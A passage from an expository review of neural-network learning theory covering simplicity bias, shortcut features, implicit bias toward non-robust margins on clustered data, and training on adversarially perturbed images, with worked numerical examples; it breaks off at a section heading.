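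Loss and initialisation are unlikely to explain the difference. Both groups used cross-entropy, and Shah and colleagues' result held for a wide range of starting weights. Depth is harder to rule out, because a network with ten hidden layers may form eleven boundaries more easily than one with a single hidden layer. Training both kinds of network on both datasets would show how much depth matters.

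Unlike in Shah and colleagues' theorem, the gradient contributions to the complex feature's weights don't cancel here. The average position in the alternating feature is −10 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The first gradient step of a linear classifier starting from zero weights therefore changes the alternating weight in proportion to 5 and the linear weight in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.5 the alternating weight changes ten times as much, yet the trained network uses the linear feature, so the size of the initial change doesn't determine which feature the network learns.

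### Predictivity and availability

A linear feature with a small ε still determines the label, but it is harder for the network to use. Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, and they varied it separately from how well the feature predicts the label.

Each of their examples starts with two numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Given the label y, these are Gaussian with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The predictivity of a feature with mean yμ is Φ(μ), so a μ of 1.28 gives 0.9. The input is

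x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how much information it carries about the label.

To measure a network's reliance on the shortcut, Hermann and colleagues recorded its decisions ŷ on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. With decisions coded as −1 and +1, the measure is

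reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. If a classifier's decisions match the sign of z_s on 90% of the grid and the sign of z_c on 60%, its reliance is (2 × 0.9 − 1) − (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Even the optimal classifier usually relies somewhat on the shortcut. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the optimal score is proportional to z_c + 0.4z_s. Shortcut bias is therefore the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

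With a core predictivity of 0.9, fully connected ReLU networks preferred the more available feature, the shortcut, when both features were equally predictive. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. One of Hermann and colleagues' example networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with depth, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. The networks were trained on squared error, so the bias doesn't depend on cross-entropy.

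Linear networks are unbiased on these data because the classes overlap. No linear classifier fits the training set perfectly, so the squared loss has a single best linear decision rule, which doesn't depend on how large each feature is. In the earlier example, many classifiers fitted the data perfectly, and feature size influenced which of them gradient descent reached. The one it reached was three times as sensitive to the larger of two equally informative features.

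Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel, in place of the network. They rescaled each feature slightly and compared how much the predictions changed. In a linear network, both features had the same effect. In a ReLU network, the predictions were more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, which is half the distance between the class averages along that feature. The predictions are therefore more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's.

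This theory gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two features' effects first differ in the ninth derivative, so a small rescaling produces almost no difference between them. The proof also assumes that the classes have very little spread and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues made images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each colour predicted the label imperfectly. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18 relied on it too much, even when it was less predictive. On the Waterbirds photographs, networks were more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. They relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when parts of the background or the background's colour were removed.

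The comparison with an optimal classifier may overstate the network's bias on photographs. The optimal classifier is given the kind of bird in each image, but the network has to learn to recognize it, in one experiment from only 1,200 images. Some of the network's reliance on the background may come from having too little data to learn to tell the birds apart.

### When a complex feature is worth its cost

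Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the effect of the amount of data by comparing training with compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a predictor p and then use its predictions to encode the labels. For N examples, the expected total is

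L(p) + N·h(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and h(p) is its average cross-entropy in bits per label. A complex predictor gives the shorter total when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (h_simple − h_complex).

In an invented example, a background colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy and takes 50 bits to describe. An object's shape gives 99% accuracy and takes 2,000 bits. A combination of clues specific to where the photographs were taken gives 99.9% accuracy and takes 20,000 bits. If each predictor's confidence matches its accuracy, encoding each label takes a further 0.469, 0.081 and 0.011 bits respectively. The table gives the total number of bits.

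| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Location clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **519** | 2,081 | 20,011 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | **2,808** | 20,114 |
| 1,000,000 | 469,000 | 82,800 | **31,400** |

The network switches to shape after about 5,000 examples, and to the location clues after about 260,000. The first switch improves accuracy on photographs from new places if the link between colour and label changes from place to place. The second reduces that accuracy because the location clues don't apply in new places. More data can therefore help or harm, depending on which features the network switches between.

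To apply this to networks, Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training a network on more and more examples while shuffling every feature except the one of interest. At each stage they measure the loss on the next examples and subtract the final loss, then they add up the differences. For example, if the loss is on average 0.5 bits above its final value over the first 1,000 examples and then levels off, the estimate is 500 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

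One test of the theory used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units to classify images of handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one setting, the digit always determined the label, while its colour matched the label only 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large, so more data made them more robust to changes in colour.

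In the other setting, the digit matched the label 85% of the time. Each image also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along its right edge. The patterns came in two groups of 50, and a pattern's group determined which colour went with which label. A network that memorised all the patterns could therefore predict the label perfectly from the watermark and the colour. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermark with more data. The switch improved accuracy on similar images but made the networks depend on patterns that may not appear in other images.

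Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the switches were gradual because networks can use two features at once, while the theory compares predictors that each use a different one. The test is also not fully independent, because Marty and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by how quickly the same kind of network learns it alone, and so use one learning experiment to predict another. The agreement is still informative, because networks might have failed to learn a feature that is easy to learn alone when a simpler one was present, as in gradient starvation.

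The theory also fits the earlier experiments reasonably well. If two features determine the label perfectly, the more complex one predicts it no better, so the network should use the simpler one however much data there is. Shah and colleagues' networks used the simpler, linear feature. In Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' data, a smaller ε plausibly makes the linear feature harder to learn, because the network needs more examples to distinguish it from noise, and the number of thresholds doesn't measure this difficulty.

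Shah and colleagues' unreliable linear feature is a harder case, because their networks ignored slabs that would have improved accuracy. The linear feature almost completely determines nine-tenths of the labels but gives no information about the rest, which take 1 bit each to encode. Over 40,000 examples, using the slabs could therefore save about 4,000 bits. If learning the slabs adds more than that to the description, ignoring them keeps it shorter, and a large enough training set should make the networks switch to the slabs.

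### Parity features in MLPs and transformers

The compression theory leaves out the number of training steps. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows why this matters, using features that are easy to describe but hard for networks to learn. Each feature consists of d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. No group of bits smaller than that subset predicts the label. With d = 22 there are 705,432 possible subsets, so someone who knows the rule needs only 20 bits of information to identify the right one, but a network may need tens of thousands of examples. The relevant measure is therefore how hard a feature is for a particular kind of network to learn, which Marty and colleagues try to measure.

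Paren compared a fully connected network, or MLP, with a small transformer. With 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. For the transformer, more data helped at first and then hurt. The table shows its accuracy on training and test examples, both with a fixed 10,000 steps and with a number of steps proportional to training set size. Random guessing gives 50%.

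| Training examples | 18 bits, fixed steps (train / test) | 18 bits, scaled steps (train / test) | 22 bits, scaled steps (train / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% | 83.1% / 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% | 82.2% / 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% | 90.4% / 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% | 87.6% / 60.0% |
| 240,000 | – | 100% / 100% | 77.1% / 70.2% |

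With a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorises the smallest training set without learning the parity, and can't fit the largest one at all. The second failure is due to too few steps, since the transformer learns the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples when it gets ten times as many. But extra steps don't remove the slowdown completely. At 22 bits, the transformer fits 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, even with ten times as many steps, although its test accuracy is higher. Both schedules use 10,000 steps for 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference in test accuracy at 18 bits roughly shows how much results vary between runs.

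When Paren made the parities less predictive, the MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer was better at learning the underlying rule. The transformer did worse on long parities. These differences may not come from the architecture alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and only it was trained with weight decay and dropout, both of which can discourage memorisation.

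Paren also combined five short parities, each 60% predictive, with a longer one that always gave the correct label. A majority vote of the five weak features would be right only 68% of the time, so learning the strong one would save many bits. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted about 99.9% of the training set but mostly failed to use the strong feature when it had 10 or more bits. When every training batch contained new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse. The transformer saw more than 25 million examples over 100,000 steps, enough to save more bits than would plausibly be needed to describe the strong feature. Marty and colleagues trained their networks until the loss stopped improving, so their theory may not apply when training ends before the network has learned the feature.

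Training the transformer repeatedly on a small set of examples before introducing more can help. Paren tried three schedules with 80,000 examples available. The best used only a tenth of them for the first 90% of training and all of them after that. Paren suggests that more varied data make the gradient noisier relative to the signal that identifies the relevant bits, but hasn't yet measured the gradients to test this.

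## Clustered data: accurate classifiers with nearby boundaries

In the datasets with competing features, every input contained every feature, so a network could classify all the inputs using just one feature. Real classes are often more varied. A class of animals may include birds and frogs, and a direction that identifies birds is of little use on a photograph of a frog. A simple model of this variety is a set of k clusters, each with its own centre and one label, with many clusters sharing a label. A classifier needs all k directions to classify the whole dataset, but only one matters for each input. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient training on such data produces networks that are accurate on new inputs but have boundaries much closer to the data than necessary.

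### Two ways to separate a hundred clusters

Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half of them positive and half negative. The centres are perpendicular to each other and have length 100, and the inputs lie so close to them that each cluster is almost a point. Any two centres are 100√2, or about 141, apart, so the best possible margin is half that, about 71. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, achieves this margin.

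A linear classifier can separate the clusters with w equal to the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. At a positive centre μ, the score w·μ is 100² = 10,000, because the other centres are perpendicular to μ and contribute nothing. The length of w is √100 × 100 = 1,000, so the boundary is only 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 away. The shortest path to it moves the input by 1 along the directions of each of the 100 centres. Each of these moves lowers the score by 100, so all 100 reduce it to zero.

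A network with one hidden neuron per cluster does much better. Neuron j computes max(0, 4μⱼ·x/10,000 − 2) and has an output weight of +1 or −1, according to the cluster's label. It outputs 2 at its own centre and is inactive at every other centre, where its input is −2. An input at a cluster centre has to move 50 towards the origin to bring the network's output to zero. It also has to move 50 in the direction of an opposite-class centre to change the predicted label, for a total distance of 50√2, or about 71.

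The linear classifier is sensitive to all 100 informative directions at every input, while the network responds to small moves only along the direction of the input's own centre. The linear classifier is fragile only because small moves along many directions add up, so measuring one direction at a time would hide this difference. Along its own centre's direction, an input is 100 from the linear boundary but only 50 from the point where the network's output reaches zero. Along the direction of any single negative centre, a positive input is 100 from both boundaries.

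### What holds for trained networks

Frei and colleagues generate each input by picking one of the k clusters at random and adding Gaussian noise to its centre, with standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. The centres have length √d and need only be nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest dot product between two centres, ignoring its sign, and Δ = 4σ√d ln d allows for the noise, the condition is

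k(p + Δ + 1) ≤ (d − Δ + 1)/10.

In the example, p is zero, and the condition holds if a typical noise vector is shorter than about 0.24. With σ = 1, the condition fails in 10,000 dimensions for any number of clusters, so the theorems apply to noise that large only in much higher dimensions.

The network has one hidden layer of any width, with biases, and training adjusts both layers. The results about training apply to every KKT point of the max-margin problem, and so to the limit of gradient flow once the training loss is small enough. There are three main results:

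- With at least k ln²(d) training examples, every KKT point is very likely to be accurate on new inputs. For the example this means about 8,500 examples. The theorem also has an upper limit on the training set, which grows faster than any power of d and is about 54 million here if the result is to hold with 99% probability.
- A network with at least k hidden neurons exists that is accurate and whose boundary is more than √d/8 away from almost every new input. The construction is the one with a neuron for each cluster.
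- If each label has at least a fraction c of the clusters, a single vector z of length at most order √(d/(c²k)) changes the decision on almost every new input at any KKT point. It points along the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting z changes the decision on positive inputs, and adding it does so on negative ones.

The number of examples needed for accuracy is close to the minimum, since no method can classify a cluster that is missing from its training data. A KKT network classifies a new input correctly because the input has a large dot product with the training examples from its own cluster and only small ones with the rest. The training set's size has an upper limit because a huge sample would contain a few inputs that the noise has moved close to a cluster with the other label. The network would have to fit these as if they were wrongly labelled.

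When c is constant, the best possible boundary is farther from the data than the trained one by a factor of order √k. The theorem therefore establishes little when there are only a few clusters. It also omits constants, so it doesn't give a specific distance for 100 clusters.

Since z depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, someone who knew the data could compute its direction without seeing the network. The same perturbation would work on every network of this kind, whatever its width or starting weights. Real adversarial perturbations also often work on many inputs and carry over from one network to another.

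The condition on the clusters also implies that a linear classifier can separate the data. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results still hold with many more clusters, when the data are no longer linearly separable.

### Why the KKT conditions produce averages

In the example with 100 clusters, one can work out the KKT conditions almost completely by hand. If the training set has one example at each centre, the conditions make the weight vector of a hidden neuron with a positive output weight a sum of positive centres minus a sum of negative centres, with non-negative coefficients. The neuron's bias b follows the same equation with each input replaced by 1, so b is the total of the positive centres' coefficients minus the total of the negative centres' coefficients. A centre can have a non-zero coefficient only if the neuron is active on it or exactly at its threshold.

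1. Suppose the neuron subtracts a negative centre with coefficient h. Its input at that centre is then b − 10,000h, which can't be below zero, so b is at least 10,000h. If the neuron subtracts no centres, b is a sum of positive terms. In both cases b is positive, unless all the neuron's weights are zero.
2. Since b is positive, the neuron is active at all 50 positive centres.
3. All 50 positive centres must therefore appear in the sum. The only exception would be a centre whose coefficient λ in the KKT equation is zero, and such a centre would score less than the ones that do appear. Those score exactly 1, which is the lowest score the constraints allow, so no centre can be left out.

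Every neuron with a positive output weight adds up all the positive centres. It may also subtract negative centres, but by the first step of the argument, their coefficients are at most 0.5% of the average coefficient of the positive centres. The same argument, with the labels reversed, applies to neurons with negative output weights. The robust network needs a bias of −2 in each neuron to keep it inactive on other clusters, but the KKT conditions rule out negative biases here.

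This also limits the margin. At a positive centre, all the neurons with negative output weights are either active or exactly at their thresholds, so a small move towards the negative centres immediately increases their activations. Adding about 2% of each of the 50 negative centres lowers the network's output from 1 to 0. This move has length 0.02 × √50 × 100, or about 14, so the boundary is within about 14 of every centre, however wide the network is.

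With noisy clusters the coefficients are less regular, but Frei and colleagues prove that the clusters' total contributions to the neurons of their own label are all of the same order. The output then changes quickly along z, because z has a component along every cluster centre.

### Nearly perpendicular training examples

The argument grew out of *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), where the training examples themselves are nearly perpendicular. With m examples of length √d and a constant share of each label, one perturbation of order √(d/m) changes the decision on every training example at any KKT point. There is again a network whose boundary is at a distance of order √d from the examples. The theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is now the largest absolute dot product between two examples. For random points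 on a sphere, this allows only about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Vardi and colleagues explain the result by comparing two example networks, one with biases and one without. Both have one neuron for each training example and give every example a score of 1. Removing the biases shortens the parameter vector, whose length the margin problem minimizes. But it also puts each neuron at its threshold on every example but its own, so a small perturbation can activate many neurons at once.

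The table below shows the same comparison for the 100 clusters and adds a third network with one neuron per label. Each network gives every centre a score of 1, and its output and incoming weights are balanced to make the parameter vector as short as possible.

| Hidden neurons | Distance from a centre to zero output | Squared parameter length |
|---|---|---|
| One per label, no bias | 10 | 0.28 |
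| One per cluster, no bias | 14 | 2 |
| One per cluster, with a negative bias | 50 | 200 |

The most robust network has a squared parameter length about 700 times that of the least robust one, mostly because of its biases. The inputs have length 100, so small weights can produce a large response. A bias isn't multiplied by the input, so it has to be large to cancel half of the neuron's weighted input. The table also shows that giving each cluster its own neuron is not enough for robustness, since without a negative bias this moves the boundary only from a distance of 10 to 14.

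The experiments in the same paper suggest that the theorem's limit on the number of examples is stricter than necessary. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 in the largest case. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the decision on all of these. With as many examples as dimensions, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in normal practice, and networks trained on random labels cannot generalise to new inputs. The cluster theorems show that the same weakness can also occur in networks that generalise well.

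### Averaging before the limit

KKT points describe only the limit of infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent over a finite number of steps and reached a similar conclusion. In their setup, the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the noise has σ = 1, and the starting weights are very small. The output weights are fixed, half positive and half negative.

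They proved that every positive neuron's weight vector soon comes close to a sum of the positive centres with nearly equal coefficients, and that the same holds for the negative neurons and negative centres. The network is then almost perfectly accurate on new inputs, but perturbations of order √(d/k) change nearly all its decisions. The result holds from about 1/η steps, where η is the step size, until a time that grows exponentially with roughly √k.

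The noise helps explain why the neurons don't specialise. A typical noise vector is as long as a centre, so a neuron with random starting weights is active on some examples from nearly every cluster. Each positive example that activates a positive neuron adds a multiple of itself to the neuron's weights. The positive clusters therefore all contribute to the weights of every positive neuron from the start, and the two-class labels don't distinguish between these clusters.

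The proof requires the dimension d to be of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples to be at least of order k⁷. For ten clusters, ignoring constants, that means ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Li and colleagues saw the same averaging with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, so the proof requires far more of both than is necessary in practice.

They also looked for averaging in CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network and trained only those two layers. With two labels, each neuron's weights were about equally aligned with the average features of all five classes in its group. With ten labels, each output's weights were aligned mainly with its own class. Earlier training had already organised the features, so this test shows averaging in the final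 layers but provides little evidence about how deep networks combine patterns in pixels.

### What finer labels change

If each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of just one of two classes, gradient descent can find a robust solution. Li and colleagues proved this for a network with k outputs, a few neurons for each output and no biases. After training, each neuron's weights point along a single cluster centre. Li and colleagues then get a two-class decision by adding the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. This classifier withstands almost every perturbation up to a length of order √d, which is the best possible order.

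The network in the table with one neuron per cluster and no bias was not robust, so the conversion to probabilities must matter. Suppose an input lies at the centre of a positive cluster, which has a logit of 10, while all other clusters have logits of zero. Adding 2% of every negative centre raises the logit of each negative cluster to 0.2. The 50 negative clusters would cancel the positive one if the decision compared the sum of the logits in each class, but probabilities depend on exponentials of the logits. The negative clusters contribute 50e^0.2, or about 61, compared with e^10, or about 22,000, for the correct cluster. The exponential therefore keeps many small responses from outweighing a large one, as the negative biases do.

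Finer labels alone don't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues constructed another network whose neuron for cluster j has weights equal to μⱼ plus the sum of all cluster centres with the same two-class label as cluster j. It identifies the clusters almost perfectly and has a tiny training loss, but perturbations of order √(d/k) change its two-class decisions. With k labels, the implicit bias of gradient descent from small starting weights avoids this solution and leads to a good margin, although the same bias leads to a poor margin with two labels.

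On the synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels were also more robust than networks trained with two. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the two image datasets. However, they made the two-class decision by adding and subtracting logits instead of probabilities, so they tested a different classifier from the one in the theorem. The results are stronger evidence that finer labels help in practice than that the proposed mechanism is correct.

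### An activation function that separates the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and changed the activation function. A neuron with weights w outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. Inputs that are not closely aligned with the neuron therefore have much less effect when p is larger.

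Their data form k clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1 and Gaussian noise around each centre. They compare a ReLU classifier that uses the average direction of each label with a classifier that has a neuron for each cluster and p of at least 2. Both are accurate when the noise is small enough relative to the dimension. The averaging classifier fails against perturbations slightly longer than 1/√k, while the other withstands perturbations of length up to nearly √2/2. For 100 clusters with centres scaled to length 100, these distances are 10 and about 71.

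Raising the ReLU to a power p has much the same effect as the exponential did with finer labels. If 2% of every negative centre is added to an input at a positive centre, each negative neuron outputs 0.02 with a plain ReLU, and the 50 outputs add up to 1. With p = 3, each outputs 0.000008 and the total is 0.0004, so the network needs no bias to keep small responses from adding up.

A larger power also changes which directions the neurons learn. While the weights are still tiny, each positive centre pulls on a positive neuron in proportion to the cosine between them raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with two centres. With an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), both centres pull equally, which makes the cosines more equal. With p = 2, the ratio of the pulls is 1.2, the same as that of the cosines, so the balance doesn't change. With p = 3, the ratio is 1.44, so the larger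 cosine grows relative to the smaller. This is why Min and Vidal expect training to separate the clusters only when p is 3 or more, although p = 2 would be enough for the finished classifier to be robust.

Min and Vidal proved that these classifiers are robust but only conjectured that gradient flow finds them. Their theorem about training covers only the early phase, with one example at each centre. It shows that neurons close to a label's average direction stay there when p = 1, and that neurons can't move closer to it when p is at least 3. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU, in a slightly different setting with fixed output weights.

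In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 1 learned the two averages, and networks with p = 3 learned all ten centres. A larger p also made networks more robust when they classified MNIST digits as odd or even. But these networks used ordinary starting weights, and their neurons did not learn individual digits, so something other than a clean separation of clusters must explain at least part of the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that a larger p preserves more variety in the hidden layer's outputs.

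### When the max-margin solution is also the robust one

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, give a case where an ordinary ReLU network approaches the best possible margin. The training set has only two points, x = 1 with a positive label and x = −1 with a negative one, and the network is

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

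Once the average exponential loss falls below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The boundary is then at zero, halfway between the points.

This doesn't contradict the cluster theorems. Each label here has only one point, so the average of a label's points is the point itself, and averaging doesn't reduce the margin. The poor margins in the other cases depend on having many clusters for each label.

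Ordinary gradient descent reaches the same limit but slowly. Late in training each neuron is active on only one of the two points, so its weight and bias change by equal amounts. This leaves w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ at constant values. The boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary's distance from the midpoint therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, except in the rare case where the constant is zero.

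Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but how much it matters depends on the precision required. Starting from w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, w₂ = −1 and b₂ = 0.8, the boundary begins at 0.4. When ηt reaches 10,000, the boundary is at about 0.04, giving a margin of 0.96 out of a possible 1. Moving it to 0.02 takes about 10,000 times as many steps. In this example, gradient descent therefore achieves most of the possible margin fairly quickly and is very slow only over the last few per cent.

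Smorodinsky and colleagues also argue, plausibly but without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can occur in part of a larger network.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Networks can also be sensitive to directions that contain no data. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied training sets that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Gradient steps never change the part of a hidden neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace, so that part keeps its random initial value, as in a fully connected network trained on low-pass images.

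Their network has m hidden neurons without biases. The hidden-layer weights start with variance 1/d and are the only ones trained, while the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. If ℓ is the number of dimensions outside the subspace and a neurons are active on an input, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace very likely has length at least √(aℓ/(2md)).

The 100 cluster centres span only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions, so ℓ is 9,900. If half the neurons are active, the bound is about 0.5, and the typical slope is about 0.7. An input with a score of 5 would then be about 7 from the boundary, if the slope stayed constant. This is closer than the linear classifier's boundary, which is at a distance of 10, and the move leads away from all the data instead of towards another class.

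The slope may change as neurons switch on or off, so a steep slope doesn't prove that the boundary is close. Melamed and colleagues proved separately that a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace can change the decision. Its length is at most of order √(d/ℓ) times the input's score if a constant fraction of the neurons opposing the decision is active. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits the network in the example to about 20 hidden neurons. The bound on the gradient holds without this limit on width.

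This doesn't contradict the exact invariance of KKT networks to such directions, which holds only in the limit of unlimited training. The trained part of the weights grows so slowly that, after any realistic number of training steps, the initial weights can still have a considerable effect.

Smaller starting weights reduce this sensitivity. If they are a tenth as large and training produces the same scores, the slope perpendicular to the data is a tenth as steep and the boundary in those directions is about ten times as far away. Weight decay also reduces the sensitivity by shrinking what remains of the starting weights. Melamed and colleagues found in experiments that both measures move the boundary farther from the data, and they suggest that the same may be true of deeper networks.

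These results are evidence against the claim in *Hold me tight!* that networks create boundaries only where they identify discriminative features. The directions outside the subspace contain no information about the label, yet the boundary can be close to the data along them. In that paper, the networks trained on low-pass images did become approximately invariant to the missing frequencies, but their training included weight decay.

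Real images only approximately satisfy the assumption that the data lie in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 90% of the variance lies in 98 directions for CIFAR-10 and 86 for MNIST. The other directions in CIFAR-10 still contain some variation, so training can change the weights along them, and the theorem doesn't apply exactly. The border pixels of MNIST digits fit the assumption more closely because they never vary in the training set.

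## Training on adversarially perturbed images

An adversarial perturbation might exploit real patterns in the data, such as the directions of cluster centres, or an accident of one network, such as its random starting weights. One way to tell these apart is to train a new network on perturbed images and see what it learns.

### Relabelling perturbed images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and used it to build a new training set:

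1. Take a training image x with label y and choose a target class t.
2. Take 100 gradient steps that make the network classify the image as t, keeping the total change within a Euclidean length of 0.5.
3. Add the perturbed image to the new set with the label t.

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, moves each number by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbed images look the same as the originals, so their labels look wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

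In one version, they chose the target class t at random. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so every image of class 3 was perturbed towards class 4 and labelled 4. They repeated both versions, with perturbations of length up to 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
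|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, by contrast, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs.

With random targets, an image's new label is related only to the perturbation, not to the visible content. The test images are unperturbed, so the new network can classify them only if the patterns in the perturbations also occur in ordinary images of the target class. One possible flaw is that the perturbations might slightly strengthen visible features of the target. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a separate analysis by Goh found that such leakage gives only a small amount of test accuracy.

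The second version rules out this explanation more directly. The visible content now predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would assign every test image to the next class and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from something else in the images.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to useful but non-robust features. They scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of −1 and +1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. For example, a coordinate that always equals 0.1y predicts the label perfectly, but an adversary who can change it by 0.25 can reverse its sign on every input. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on its size relative to the permitted change.

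### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

A small case of Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model, which has two Gaussian classes, shows how the second version can work. Suppose the label y is ±1, the first input coordinate has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. The sign of the first coordinate matches the label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second matches it 98% of the time. In the best linear classifier, each weight is proportional to the coordinate's mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 20) and an accuracy of 98.7%.

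The most efficient perturbation against a linear classifier is parallel to its weight vector, so here it lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. A perturbation of length 0.5 towards the wrong class changes that coordinate's mean from 0.2y to −0.3y, and the first coordinate's mean only from y to 0.98y. If we then give every perturbed input the opposite label, t = −y, the means in terms of the new labels are −0.98t for the first coordinate and 0.3t for the second.

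The best classifier for this new set has weights of about (−0.98, 30). It learns the first feature backwards and the second correctly, and the second dominates. It is 94.4% accurate on unperturbed inputs, although every label in its training set was wrong. This result requires an informative feature small enough for the perturbation to reverse. If both coordinates were as large as the first, the new classifier would learn both backwards.

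Random targets work for a different reason, which is that a weak pattern can dominate when all the examples share it. Suppose a linear classifier takes one gradient step from zero weights on 50,000 perturbed inputs. Each perturbation has length 0.5 and, once multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), points in the same direction, so together they contribute a vector of length 25,000. The images have random labels, so they mostly cancel. If a typical image has length 10 after subtracting the average image, their sum has a length of only about √50,000 × 10, or 2,236. The new weights therefore point almost exactly in the same direction as those of the classifier used to make the perturbations.

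This calculation also suggests the objection that the new classifier is only copying the old one through the perturbations, which is true in a sense. But the old weights were built from training images, and any noise in them doesn't help to classify new images. Accuracy on test images is therefore evidence that the perturbations contain information about the classes, whichever network produced them.

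Ilyas and colleagues' comparison of architectures supports this. They trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. Those that reached higher accuracy on clean images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training. We would expect this if perturbations transfer between networks because the networks use the same non-robust features.

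### Perturbations that teach nothing about the classes

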